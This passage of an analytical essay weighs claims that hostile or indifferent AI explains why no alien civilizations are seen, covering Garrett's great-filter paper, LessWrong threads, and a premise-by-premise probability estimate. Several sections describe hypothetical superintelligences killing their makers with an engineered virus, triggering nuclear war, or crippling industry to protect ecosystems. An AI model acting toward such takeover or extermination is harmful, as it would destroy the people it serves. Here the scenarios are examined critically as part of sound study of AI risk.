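In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett of the Jodrell Bank observatory estimates that a civilization lasts only 100 to 200 years after it begins to communicate by radio. He assumes that other technological civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that they all develop AI early. AI is mainly a problem of computing, so it advances quickly. Settling another planet is slower, because engineers have to deal with energy, materials and a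 hostile environment. A civilization therefore develops superintelligence while all its members still live on one planet, where a single disaster can kill everyone.

He puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1, and he adopts an optimistic 0.1 for the factors that cover life, intelligence and technology. That gives

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

so a lifetime L of 100 to 200 years means that one or two civilizations are transmitting in the galaxy at any time. Garrett says this is consistent with the failure of radio searches to find any.

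N in the Drake equation counts only the civilizations that exist at the same moment. If new civilizations appear at a rate of 0.01 per year, one appears every century, or about 100 million over the galaxy's ten billion years. Hart wanted to know why none of them ever came here. If only one in a million had survived its AI, a hundred civilizations would have had the chance to settle the galaxy, most of them long before humans existed.

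Even Garrett's figure for radio depends on there being almost no exceptions. It would not hold if a typical civilization transmitted for 150 years but a few did so for a billion.

| Share that transmit for a billion years | Average lifetime | Civilizations transmitting now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 years | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10 million | 250 years | 2.5 |
| 1 in a million | 1,150 years | about 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about a million years | about 10,000 |

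We can't tell from the radio searches whether lifetimes are really so short. If civilizations lasted 10,000 years, Garrett's formula would give 100 of them, or one for every billion stars. One of the surveys he cites observed 1,327 nearby stars. The chance that at least one of those stars had a civilization would have been about one in a million, so the survey would almost certainly have found nothing even if civilizations lasted that long. Garrett says that today's large radio telescopes see too little of the sky to have much chance of finding a handful of civilizations, and he recommends instruments that watch all of it.

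L measures how long a civilization can be detected, so a short L doesn't have to mean that the civilization died. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) attributes a narrow detection window to accelerating technology. A civilization that stopped using radio because it had something better would have the same L as one that a superintelligence had killed.

Garrett describes two ways AI might end a civilization. In the first, rival groups use AI in their weapons before anyone has built a superintelligence, and the speed of the machines' decisions turns a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. That would leave a silent planet, but Hart thought nuclear war could hardly have destroyed all of 10,000 civilizations, and Garrett's explanation requires it to have destroyed all of 100 million.

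In his other scenario, a superintelligence no longer needs its makers and gets rid of them, perhaps with an engineered virus. If such machines are as hard to control as Garrett believes, this could happen on a great many planets, but it would leave a superintelligence on each of them, so it doesn't explain the silence. The war scenario does explain the silence, but not why such a war would happen everywhere. Garrett's argument looks stronger than it is because he treats the two scenarios as the same filter.

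He comes very close to the visibility argument. A civilization of machines, he writes, would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. He notes that astronomers have found no civilization using the power of a whole star or galaxy, and takes this as further support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. This absence does support some kind of filter, but if machines are good at spreading, it is evidence against the one he proposes, in which the machines outlive their makers. His conclusion mentions both the biological and the machine civilization dying out, but he gives no reason besides the war for the machines to die, so he sidesteps the objection.

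The same difficulty affects Garrett's advice. He wants humanity to regulate AI, which he thinks may be close to impossible, and to settle other planets so that one disaster cannot kill everyone. A second planet would protect us well against a pandemic or a war, but much less against a machine that is better at space travel than we are.

Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) introduced Garrett's paper to readers of a long-running website about interstellar flight, and described AI as a possible filter on the lifetime of any technological civilization. Garrett has to show that the filter applies to all such civilizations.

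### Machines that stop when their makers die

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) thinks civilizations die out because their members stop having enough children. He discusses AI only when he asks what happens to the machines they leave behind.

A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay the same size. The world average fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. Dougan calculates that if it eventually settled at 1.35, ten million people would be left by about 2550 and fewer than 10,000 soon after 3000. At 0.6, the population would fall to 10,000 by 2434. He expects other intelligent species to decline in the same way. They would have good medicine, contraception and no predators, and their lives would be comfortable enough that having children competed with everything else they could do.

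For this to be the filter, every group within every species has to keep having too few children. A LessWrong member explained the problem in 2023, in the comments on *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*. The member's point was that any group that has many children and raises them to do the same, such as the Amish, will eventually make up most of the population. Suppose ten billion people have 1.35 children per woman, while a million others have four. After ten generations, or about 300 years, the first group has shrunk to about 120 million and the second has grown to about 630 million.

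This depends on the children keeping their parents' habits, and the same comment acknowledges that some groups with large families lose too many of their children to the surrounding society. But one group that keeps enough of its children would be sufficient. Dougan's forecast may be a fair warning about the next century or two, but it would still be a poor explanation for a galaxy with nobody in it.

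Unlike Bailey, he considers the visibility objection. He asks why, if machines do more and more of the work as populations shrink, we don't see them colonizing the galaxy. He answers that machines never become conscious. They remain tools, and when the last of their makers dies, they are no longer needed and stop operating. He then argues in the other direction that machines will not become conscious, because if they did, we would see them spreading through the universe.

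It's not clear what consciousness has to do with it. A robot that mines asteroids and builds copies of itself doesn't need to feel anything, and it will continue for as long as it is programmed to. Dougan's own timetable also weakens his argument, because it leaves centuries in which machines do most of the work and people are still alive to give them orders. A single order to launch self-replicating probes would be enough.

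Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, had made a similar point a decade earlier in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a LessWrong thread about AIs that come to a halt. An AI could build simple probes that would continue after it broke down. If many AIs had crashed before our time, he thought, at least one would surely have built them. Another member replied that most goals don't call for such probes. That may be so, but the filter only works if almost no AI builds them.

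Another problem with Dougan's inference about consciousness is that it assumes there were other civilizations. If life or intelligence is very rare, few civilizations have ever existed to build machines, and the sky would be empty whether or not machines can become conscious.

### Machines with no wish to expand

The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in Scientific American in 2024 that civilizations may give way to thinking machines that have no urge to spread. They reasoned that aggression and expansion come from natural selection, and that machines will not evolve that way. A LessWrong reply, *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, singled this out as an assumption. Even if no machine wants to spread, the kinds that do spread will become more common if machines copy themselves imperfectly and the copies inherit the differences. Machines could prevent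 this by copying themselves exactly, but then whether they spread would depend on the first machine's goals. To explain the Fermi paradox, practically every species would have to build a first machine that prefers not to spread.

In May 2026, the Russian astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued that civilizations become too complicated for their members to run, so they hand more and more of their decisions to AI. He reasoned that if the desire to settle the galaxy is mostly a matter of prestige and romance, a rational AI will see no point in it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, describes Popov's argument.

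Nobody dies in Popov's version, and we see no machines because they chose not to expand into space. This answers the visibility objection, but the explanation no longer involves hostile AI. Its weak point is the assumption that every AI would make the same choice. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on what you want. An AI with no interest in glory might still want a copy of its civilization somewhere safe.

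A 2026 LessWrong post defends the original claim that AI destroys its makers. Its writer had proposed three years earlier that a civilization's L ends when it builds an AI it cannot control. Unlike the academic papers, the post begins with the objection that if this kind of argument were right, we should see a galaxy full of Dyson spheres. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is among those who have raised it. The post answers that a superintelligence might hide from older rivals, prefer virtual worlds to real ones, or have a goal that concerns only its own planet. It adds that AI might never reach superintelligence, perhaps because models deteriorate when they are trained on each other's output, or because a machine finds a way to reward itself without doing any work.

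Most of this repeated arguments from 2012 to 2014, and it has the same weakness. Listing things a machine might do does not show that practically all machines would do one of them. The newest suggestion was that a superintelligence would save energy by computing in the cold outer part of its solar system, where it would look like dead rock.

Commenters found this confused. Erasing a bit does take less energy at a lower temperature. But at ten times the distance from a star, a solar panel receives a hundredth of the light, while its natural temperature falls only to about a third. Each square metre of panel can therefore power only about a thirtieth as many erasures. Moving outwards helps only if the machine already surrounds the whole star, since a bigger shell catches the same amount of light and runs cooler. Such a machine would give off as much energy in heat as the star does in light,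 so it would be nothing like a dead rock. The commenters added that a machine can shield its computers from the heat of its collectors, and that reversible computing avoids much of the energy spent on erasing bits.

The writer resorted to an argument about virtual worlds, asking why an AI would cross the universe if it could create as many universes as it liked at home. Hanson had already answered this in 1996, when he argued that virtual worlds need hardware and that more matter and energy would run more of them.

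Another LessWrong submission from 2026, which the site rejected because a language model had helped to write it, describes a hypothetical AI whose final goal is to protect the environment. The AI cripples industrial civilization because industry damages ecosystems, and it doesn't settle other planets because that would spread the damage. This is a neat answer to the visibility objection, since the same goal explains why the AI is dangerous and why it stays on its own planet.

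The submission is less successful in explaining why no civilization escapes. It argues that any species that evolved in an ecosystem will include many members who care about nature, and that one of them will sooner or later tell a capable AI to do whatever it takes to protect it. Nobody can build self-replicating probes without advanced AI, so every civilization has to live through this danger before it can leave. The submission concludes that the fraction that escapes is zero, but its argument shows only that every civilization faces the danger, not that none survives it.

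The planet would also have other AIs with other instructions, and it is hard to see why the environmentalist's machine would win every time. If its goal is to protect ecosystems in general, it has a reason to travel to other planets and stop industry there, much like the machine in the 2012 discussion whose goal was to end suffering.

### Quiet probes

Ivliev rejects the idea that everyone stays at home. He is interested in the point at which a civilization's machines can run and extend an industry away from their home planet with little help from living beings. After that, he argues, it would be cheap to send small probes to other stars with copies of the civilization's knowledge and genomes, as insurance against a disaster at home. He expresses this as

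pV > c

where p is the chance of such a disaster over a billion years, V is the value the civilization places on its own survival, and c is the cost of the probes. The formula leaves out the chance that the backup fails, and the chance that it grows into a rival. But it doesn't have to hold for everyone. Like Hart, Ivliev needs only a few civilizations that would go, and he thinks it very unlikely that all of them would refuse.

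He is right about how little energy it takes. One per cent of the speed of light is three million metres per second, so a 10-kilogram probe at that speed carries

½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

This is 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $625,000 at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Ivliev compares it to a few hours of output from a square kilometre of solar collectors in space. Perfect collectors would take about nine hours, and ones that convert a third of the sunlight into power would take a little over a day. His figure doesn't include losses at launch or the fuel for stopping. With the fusion rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, that fuel would add only about 13% to the probe's weight, though no chemical rocket could stop it. The difficult part is fitting the equipment to start an industry into ten kilograms.

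Ivliev imagines a civilization that launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. If each probe that arrives builds two or three more, there will be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. They would use little power, stay dormant most of the time and leave inhabited planets alone. They would also limit their copying to avoid becoming the plague that Sagan and Newman feared.

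Since nobody has found such a probe, Ivliev concludes that no old civilization within reach of us ever got this far. His own estimate of the number of probes weakens this conclusion. The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars, so a million to a billion probes would mean one for every 100 to 100,000 stars, and the Sun could easily have none. Even if a probe did come here, we would not have noticed a dormant 10-kilogram machine on an asteroid, and Ivliev accepts that the search for such objects has barely begun. Finding nothing so far is almost as likely if the galaxy is full of his probes as if it has none, so it is weak evidence that they aren't there. His proposal is still a good reason to look for them.

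In his account, AI is only part of the problem. He thinks the most important obstacle may come before civilizations reach the threshold, in the combined difficulty of controlling AI, governing technology and building an industry that runs itself. He roughly estimates that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that threshold. But he also says that his proposal is compatible with life or intelligence being rare, in which case there may have been hardly any civilizations for AI to stop.

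Little of this appeared in the headlines. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* suggests that superintelligences exist and account for the silence, whereas Ivliev's preferred explanation is that there are none within reach. Universe Today wrote that the successful civilizations are in a "quiet" state, but added that we may be among the first to get this far, or that the way ahead may be dangerous.

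### Faster than light

One proposal explains both why a single cause is enough and why we see nothing, but it requires new physics. Yudkowsky had written on Twitter that he doubted a superintelligence could travel faster than light, partly because of the Fermi paradox. If it could, machines from a much larger part of the universe would have had time to reach us. The 2023 LessWrong post *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* replied that he had this backwards. The post describes itself as very speculative and concedes at the start that hostile AI cannot be the filter in the normal sense.

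Suppose a hostile AI could travel so much faster than light that it took over the entire universe soon after somebody built it. The sky would look natural to everyone until then, and nobody would survive afterwards to see it. Any civilization that studies the sky must therefore be the first to do so, or very nearly the first, and will find it empty. A single AI would be enough to explain this, without millions of civilizations having to fail in the same way. An AI limited to the speed of light would not have this effect, because other civilizations would have time to arise beyond its reach, and some of them would see aliens.

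The writer listed the obvious objections. Faster-than-light travel may be impossible, and under relativity, a machine that could outrun light at will could also send messages into its own past. The writer knew of one proposed mechanism, involving the quantum vacuum, that might rule out time travel while still allowing faster-than-light travel. The universe might be so large that even a machine that multiplied exponentially could never fill it. Finally, humanity might not build a hostile AI.

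Another weakness is that the AI doesn't have to be hostile. A friendly AI that spread just as fast and left no room for new civilizations would give the first civilization the same empty sky. The writer expects a hostile one because of the doomsday argument, on which our being born so early is strange if we are about to fill the universe with happy descendants, but not if our AI is about to kill everyone. For readers who reject that argument, the proposal still explains the silence but gives no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Readers who accept SIA have a reason to reject the proposal, because it allows hardly any civilizations like ours and SIA favours worlds with many.

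One commenter thought the argument would work without faster-than-light travel, as long as the future contained very few observers. The writer disagreed, arguing that even if 99.99% of civilizations died before spreading around their own star, the survivors would be so large that most people would live in them, and our early position would still be strange. The writer found faster-than-light travel easier to believe in than a higher death rate.

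Someone else suggested that superintelligences destroy themselves, and everything near them, with careless physics experiments. Someone replied that a starship might have left beforehand, and its crew would work out what had happened and settle the universe without repeating the experiment. Most explanations of why we see no aliens fail if even one replicator succeeds in spreading.

In a later review of the post, its writer still endorsed the idea, but described it as "not directly useful, testable or actionable".

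## Tests for weakly evidenced arguments

The writer who endorsed the faster-than-light explanation also admitted that nobody could use or test it, thereby applying the kind of standard that rationalists had been proposing since 2007. Many of these standards are meant to keep people from believing an argument just because it sounds good, and later ones are meant to keep them from dismissing one just because it sounds strange. The people who proposed them seldom had the Fermi paradox in mind, but it is a hard case for all of them because there are dozens of explanations for one observation.

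### Extra details and unearned suspects

Yudkowsky (2007, *Burdensome Details*) warned that adding detail to a story can make it sound more plausible while making it less probable. Two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, but people often judge otherwise. In a 1981 experiment, 68% of subjects thought it more likely that Ronald Reagan would both support unwed mothers and cut funds for local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. A year later, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend diplomatic relations. Their estimate was higher than another group's estimate for a suspension of relations for any reason.

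Yudkowsky wanted people to feel every added detail as a burden and to ask how anyone knows it. *Burdensome Details* suggests measuring improbability in bits, each of which halves the probability. If the claim that Reagan will cut the funds has 1 bit of improbability, and the claim that he will also support unwed mothers adds 4, the whole story has 5 bits, or a probability of 1 in 32.

Yudkowsky once explained this to someone who admired a theory that universes reproduce through black holes, which advanced civilizations manufacture because universes have evolved to make them do so. He pointed out that universes are more likely to reproduce for any reason than for that particular one. Evidence that they reproduce would not be evidence for the rest of the theory. Explanations of the silent sky often have the same structure. The silence suggests that something prevents visible expansion. A writer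 who adds that the cause is a superintelligence, and that it now computes in the cold outer part of its planetary system, needs separate evidence for each addition.

Readers defended detail in two ways. One said that most detailed scenarios are only illustrations. Nobody expects events to happen exactly as in *Frankenstein*, but the novel makes the danger of reckless experiments easy to grasp. Another pointed out that a detail can raise a possibility people hadn't considered. Forecasters who had never thought of an invasion of Poland might reasonably think a diplomatic crisis more likely once somebody mentioned the invasion. They should then also raise their estimate for a crisis of any kind, so the rule still holds, but the reader was right that details can be useful. The remark that very fast machines would arrive soon after their own light was one such detail.

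In 2009, Yudkowsky's *Privileging the Hypothesis* applied a similar standard to ideas that people merely ask others to consider. In its example, the police in a town of a million people have no clues to a murder. One detective suggests considering Mortimer Snodgrass because he could have done it, and others name two of their own enemies. If a witness then reports that the killer had brown hair, and Snodgrass is the only one of the three with brown hair, the police will feel they have solved the case, though many others in the town must have brown hair too.

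Yudkowsky imagined a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond, to measure how much evidence the detective had skipped. It takes about 27 bits of evidence to narrow the boxes to ten, and only another 4 to have a better than even chance of picking the right one. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to get a hypothesis onto the shortlist.

It is not clear that AI belongs among the leading explanations for why we see no sign of other civilizations. Hart and Sagan discussed nuclear war, Hanson added ecological collapse in 1998, and academics have turned to AI since 2023. Over that time the dangers people worried about changed, but what astronomers saw stayed much the same. There are independent reasons to think AI is dangerous, so the choice is not arbitrary. But those reasons suggest only that AI might kill us, and not everything that might kill us could also keep a whole galaxy looking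 untouched.

The standard is hard to apply when people disagree about the evidence. Yudkowsky's main example was an interpretation of quantum mechanics that he thought had no evidence in its favour, but many physicists accept it.

### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In October 2007, Yudkowsky described a case in *Pascal's Mugging* where this rule seems to give an absurd answer. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion layers tall, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

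This story is complicated, so it deserves a low probability. But a few symbols can express a number of deaths so large that multiplying it by that probability hardly reduces it, which makes the expected loss from refusing immense. Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather question his understanding of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory solution, and he worried about building an AI that would take the arithmetic literally. One reader replied that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* retells the problem as a dialogue in which Pascal gives his wallet to a mugger who claims only finite powers.

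People now use "Pascal's mugging" for almost any argument that combines a low probability with high stakes, which *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* calls a bastardized version of the original problem. The post proposes that some probabilities are too small to care about, perhaps because they violate an assumption behind expected-value reasoning. A 1% chance of disaster isn't that small, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely.

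Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the trouble began with much more ordinary guesses. He had met many people who believed that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones, because the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success would be enough. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's score more, and the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate had a formula that does the same:

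adjusted score = (v × R + m × C) / (v + m)

Here v is the number of reviews, R is their average, C is the site's average score, and m is the number of imaginary reviews, each scoring C, that every beer starts with. With BeerAdvocate's values of m = 10 and C = 3.66, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

Karnofsky treated Pascal's mugging in the same way. Suppose experience tells you that the values of possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Giving each figure a weight of one divided by its variance leads to

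adjusted value = X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so more extravagant claims should influence you less.

This result depends heavily on the bell curve, in which an action worth 10 is rarer than one in 10²². If a few real actions have done far more good than the rest, as the eradication of smallpox arguably did, the adjustment is too large. The calculation also assumes that the error grows as fast as the claim. Better evidence would shrink the error, and the calculation would then keep most of a large estimate. Karnofsky trusted his intuitive objections more than his formula.

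### Arguments that nobody can check

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) began with a friend's complaint that few people have the basic skill of believing a valid argument. Alexander decided that acquiring this skill would be a terrible idea for most people. In a later repost of the essay, he recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive and contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe professors of archaeology.

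Alexander called this the correct response under Bayes's rule. If false arguments in a field convince you as often as true ones, finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change your beliefs. His examples were the simulation argument, the doomsday argument and Pascal's mugging, which no one he had met could coherently refute and no one fully lived by. The first two have played large parts in the debate about the Great Filter.

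A newcomer to that debate is in much the same position as the young Alexander. The hypothesis that civilizations are sleeping until the universe cools is persuasive until one reads the reply about the physics of erasing bits, and so is Grace's argument for a late filter until one reads about simulations. Unlike Alexander, the newcomer can't always fall back on experts. Astronomers and biologists can check claims about waste heat and the evolution of cells, but nobody has studied the motives of a superintelligence. Someone who refuses to be persuaded by arguments about those motives keeps their earlier view, which may be no better.

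Alexander saw a drawback to his policy. He thought that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or follow quacks, but that they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

A year later Karnofsky proposed a less drastic way to limit the influence of a clever argument. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) distinguishes two ways of making decisions. In sequence thinking, you build one model, make your best guess at each step, and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, you look at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limit the weight of each according to how well it would survive further investigation. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another then gets no more weight than a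 shaky argument that it is ten times as important.

One of Karnofsky's reasons is that a single error can ruin an argument with many steps. Hanson once argued for having one's body frozen at death by listing ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. At 80% each, they have about an 11% chance of all being true. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 1 in 750,000. A condition Hanson left out could lower the chance as much.

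Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking, which relies on long chains of reasoning, because it produces new ideas and makes assumptions easy to discuss. He preferred cluster thinking for the final choice between options. The argument that AI is the filter is a chain of this kind, so by this standard it is useful for suggesting what astronomers might look for. A moratorium on AI research, which Bailey wanted governments to consider, would need support from several independent lines of evidence.

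### Conclusions that suit everyone

Gregory Lewis, who had argued in 2012 that hostile AI cannot be the filter, later gave a reason to distrust some arguments before examining their steps. In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver answers that giving to the opera is best for that too. Lewis called it surprising and suspicious that the same choice would be best for both goals.

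Two measures of quality can be correlated even when different options come top on each. People who serve fast tend to be good at tennis, but the fastest servers are not the best players. When there are many options, the one that is best for the arts will probably not be best for welfare, so Oliver's love of the opera is a likelier explanation for his view. This doesn't prove him wrong, and Lewis thought Eleanor should usually keep talking to him. A weaker claim, such as that the opera does some good for welfare, would not be suspicious. Lewis admitted that he had made arguments like Oliver's in favour of charities that fight global poverty.

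People who already think AI is the greatest danger to humanity should therefore be wary when the silence of the galaxy turns out to support them, as should people who think the danger is exaggerated and find the silence reassuring. Both groups can check whether their conclusion would change if the argument failed. Lewis noticed that people often accept a new consideration that ought to change their plans, then find new reasons to keep them.

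### Ways to doubt too much

People can misuse any of these standards to dismiss unusual claims. Around 2016, Yudkowsky described a way to make almost any prediction look improbable, which he called the "multiple-stage fallacy". A critic divides an event into many stages that must all happen. Because people are reluctant to assign probabilities close to 100%, they give each stage a modest probability, and multiplying these produces a tiny number. If Hanson's ten propositions each deserved 98% instead of 80%, the chance that all of them are true would be 82%, not 11%.

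A common cause of the mistake is forgetting that the probability given to each stage should assume the earlier stages have happened. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. Multiplying one third by itself a hundred times gives a chance of about 2 in 10⁴⁸ of drawing a hundred blue beans. The true chance is one in three, because if the first bean is blue, all the others are too.

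Others replied that multiplying probabilities is fine if each one takes the earlier stages into account, so the remedy is to choose better numbers. Carlsmith adopted roughly this position in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report that divides the case for AI catastrophe into premises and gives a probability for each. He acknowledged that the answer may depend on the number of premises, since each extra one tends to lower it, and added a version with fewer premises as a check. But he warned that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to be true. Overall, he estimated a more than 10% chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He noted that multiplying the probabilities of his premises gives only a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false.

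The opposite mistake is to list many ways something could happen and give each a moderate probability. Suppose a superintelligence might stay invisible for any of eight independent reasons. If each has a 20% chance of applying, there is an 83% chance that at least one does, but at 2% each that chance is only 15%. Several of the LessWrong posts that defend AI as the filter use such a list without giving any numbers.

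Another excuse for dismissing strange ideas is the "outside view". The phrase originally meant forecasting from the record of similar cases while ignoring the details of the present one, as when a builder estimates the cost of a house from the costs of past houses. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo listed many other things people had begun to call by this name, including extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for bias by intuition, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a record of similar cases, and thought the other methods were benefiting from the original method's good reputation. He recommended that people drop the phrase and say which method they mean.

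Some readers thought this went too far. They found the broad distinction useful and wanted people to argue about how much weight to give each method, instead of avoiding the term "outside view". Kokotajlo replied that he objected to lumping the methods together and was happy to use every one of them. His advice is especially useful in discussions of the filter. Nobody has a record of what happened to other civilizations that built superintelligence, so an appeal to the outside view there must be an appeal to analogy, intuition or somebody's authority.

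Refusing to speculate also involves assumptions. Suppose a $1 million wall would save a town from $100 million in flood damage. An official who says the chance of a flood is unknowable, and so doesn't build the wall, is acting as if that chance were below 1%. Similarly, someone who ignores the silent sky because nobody understands aliens is in effect assuming that the silence isn't evidence of danger ahead for us, which would be true if the filter is early. In GiveWell's discussion of cluster thinking, Karnofsky similarly thought that effective altruists often give too little weight to what seems normal, but that most people give it far too much.

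### Critics from outside

Philosophers outside the community have tested some of the arguments rationalists rely on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom defended in 2012. It argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis and that the leading defences do not establish it. Even if power would be useful to nearly every machine, it does not follow that nearly every machine would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. One defence the paper rejects starts from misalignment, the possibility that a machine's goals will differ from ours.

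Carlsmith's approach suggests a fair reply to anyone who treats an unproven premise as a false one. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a little over 10% already allows that the thesis may well be false, and doesn't need to establish it. But the figure then depends on personal judgement, which Carlsmith himself describes as unstable and subjective, and Karnofsky advises giving such figures limited weight.

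Other critics have questioned Yudkowsky's reliability. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one member disputed how much weight people should give his estimates of AI risk. After many replies, the member wrote that the post should have either more explicitly defended its general claim about deferring to Yudkowsky or left it out. Someone with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness responded to another attack on Yudkowsky, agreeing that he is far too confident but correcting some of the attack's philosophy. A person's record is relevant when nobody can check the argument, as Lewis and Alexander both recognized. It is less useful for judging the claim about the silent sky, because people can examine that claim's premises one at a time.

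### The claim about the silent sky, premise by premise

The claim that we see no sign of alien civilizations because AI ends them needs at least four premises. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Many civilizations like ours arose near enough and early enough for us to expect to see some of them | 30% |
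| Practically all of them went on to build an AI that could end them | 50% |
| In practically every case, the AI did end them before they spread | 10% |
| Practically none of the machines did anything we could see | 10% |

The product is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.15%, which is about 1 chance in 670.

"Practically" in these premises has to mean almost without exception, since by Hart's standard a few exceptions would be enough to break the silence. The third figure is therefore the chance that some common cause makes nearly every AI deadly, just as one colour fills the whole jar of jelly beans. The chance that a given AI kills its makers is a different figure and could be much higher.

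Yudkowsky might suspect that the answer is low only because the claim is split into four stages. One check is to double or triple the figures. At 60%, 90%, 30% and 30%, the product is still only about 5%. Another is to combine the last two premises and estimate how likely it is that practically every AI of this kind would kill its makers and then leave no trace. Anyone who finds 1% too low for that has reason to raise the separate figures. The claim might also be true in other ways, such as if a single AI destroyed every other civilization. Even if these alternatives are together as probable as the original four premises combined, the total is only 0.3%.

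Most of the rival explanations need fewer premises. The first premise leaves a 70% chance that civilizations are too rare for us to expect to see any. Suppose there is also a 3% chance that they are common but some late cause other than a deadly AI stops or hides practically all of them. In the remaining cases, civilizations are common and nothing stops or hides practically all of them. Suppose the sky would look silent in only 2% of those cases. As with the three hypotheses in the 2011 argument, we multiply each probability by the chance of silence and rescale the results to sum to 100%. The claim about AI rises from 0.15% to 0.2%, rarity rises from 70% to 95%, and the other late causes rise from 3% to 4%.

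The calculation so far assumes that the last two premises are independent, meaning that a deadly AI is as likely to stay invisible as any other AI. How the two premises are related affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation. The next table keeps the probability of each at 10% and changes only how often they are true together.

| Relationship between "deadly" and "invisible" | Chance of invisible, given deadly | Claim before looking at the sky | Claim afterwards |
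|---|---|---|---|
| What makes machines deadly also makes them spread | 1% | 0.015% | 0.02% |
| No connection | 10% | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| The same cause often produces both | 50% | 0.75% | 1% |
| The same cause always produces both | 100% | 1.5% | 2% |

The first row describes machines like the paperclip maker. The last row describes something like Garrett's war, which leaves no machines behind, but it is harder to believe that nobody escapes such a war. If that doubt lowers the probability of the third premise from 10% to 1%, the product falls back to 0.15%. The objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* present a similar trade-off, because machines that do not seek power would be less likely both to kill us and to spread through space.

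Mistakes in the estimates can be correlated too. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that in models of AI catastrophe with several steps, the spread around the estimates matters at least as much as the central figures. Suppose the true probability of each of the last two premises is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The product of the two probabilities averages 1% if the errors are independent. If the estimates are always both too high or both too low, perhaps because they come from the same intuition about machines, the average is 1.8%.

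An observation can count against the claim only if the claim makes it improbable. Another empty survey of galaxies would hardly matter, because both the claim and the hypothesis that civilizations are rare predict one. A galaxy full of active machines would contradict the last premise, and an old, living civilization nearby would cast serious doubt on the third. Independent life on Mars would support the claim, because it would make civilizations more likely to be common. If it raised the probability of the first premise to 80%, and those of the other late causes in proportion, the claim's probability would rise to about 1.3%, and the other late causes would still be twenty times as probable.

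The strongest evidence humanity could produce against this claim would be building a superintelligence, surviving and settling other stars. If the claim allows at most one civilization in a million to do that, and the alternatives allow half to, success would favour the alternatives by at least 500,000 to 1. But this evidence would come too late to help decide whether to build a superintelligence.

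Few decisions depend on the answer now. Suppose someone who has studied AI systems thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end our civilization. Adding a 0.2% chance that AI practically always ends civilizations raises the estimate to 10.2%, and adding 2%, the highest figure in the table, raises it to 11.8%. The mugger's reasoning doesn't make these small changes more important, because the enormous stakes come from the danger of AI, which this person already puts at 10%.

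Someone who gave the claim a 50% probability would raise their estimate of the danger to 55%, and would have to consider Shulman's warning that other civilizations had probably tried every obvious precaution. To reach 50%, they would need reasons other than the silence for giving the four premises such high probabilities.

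## How the forums handle speculative posts

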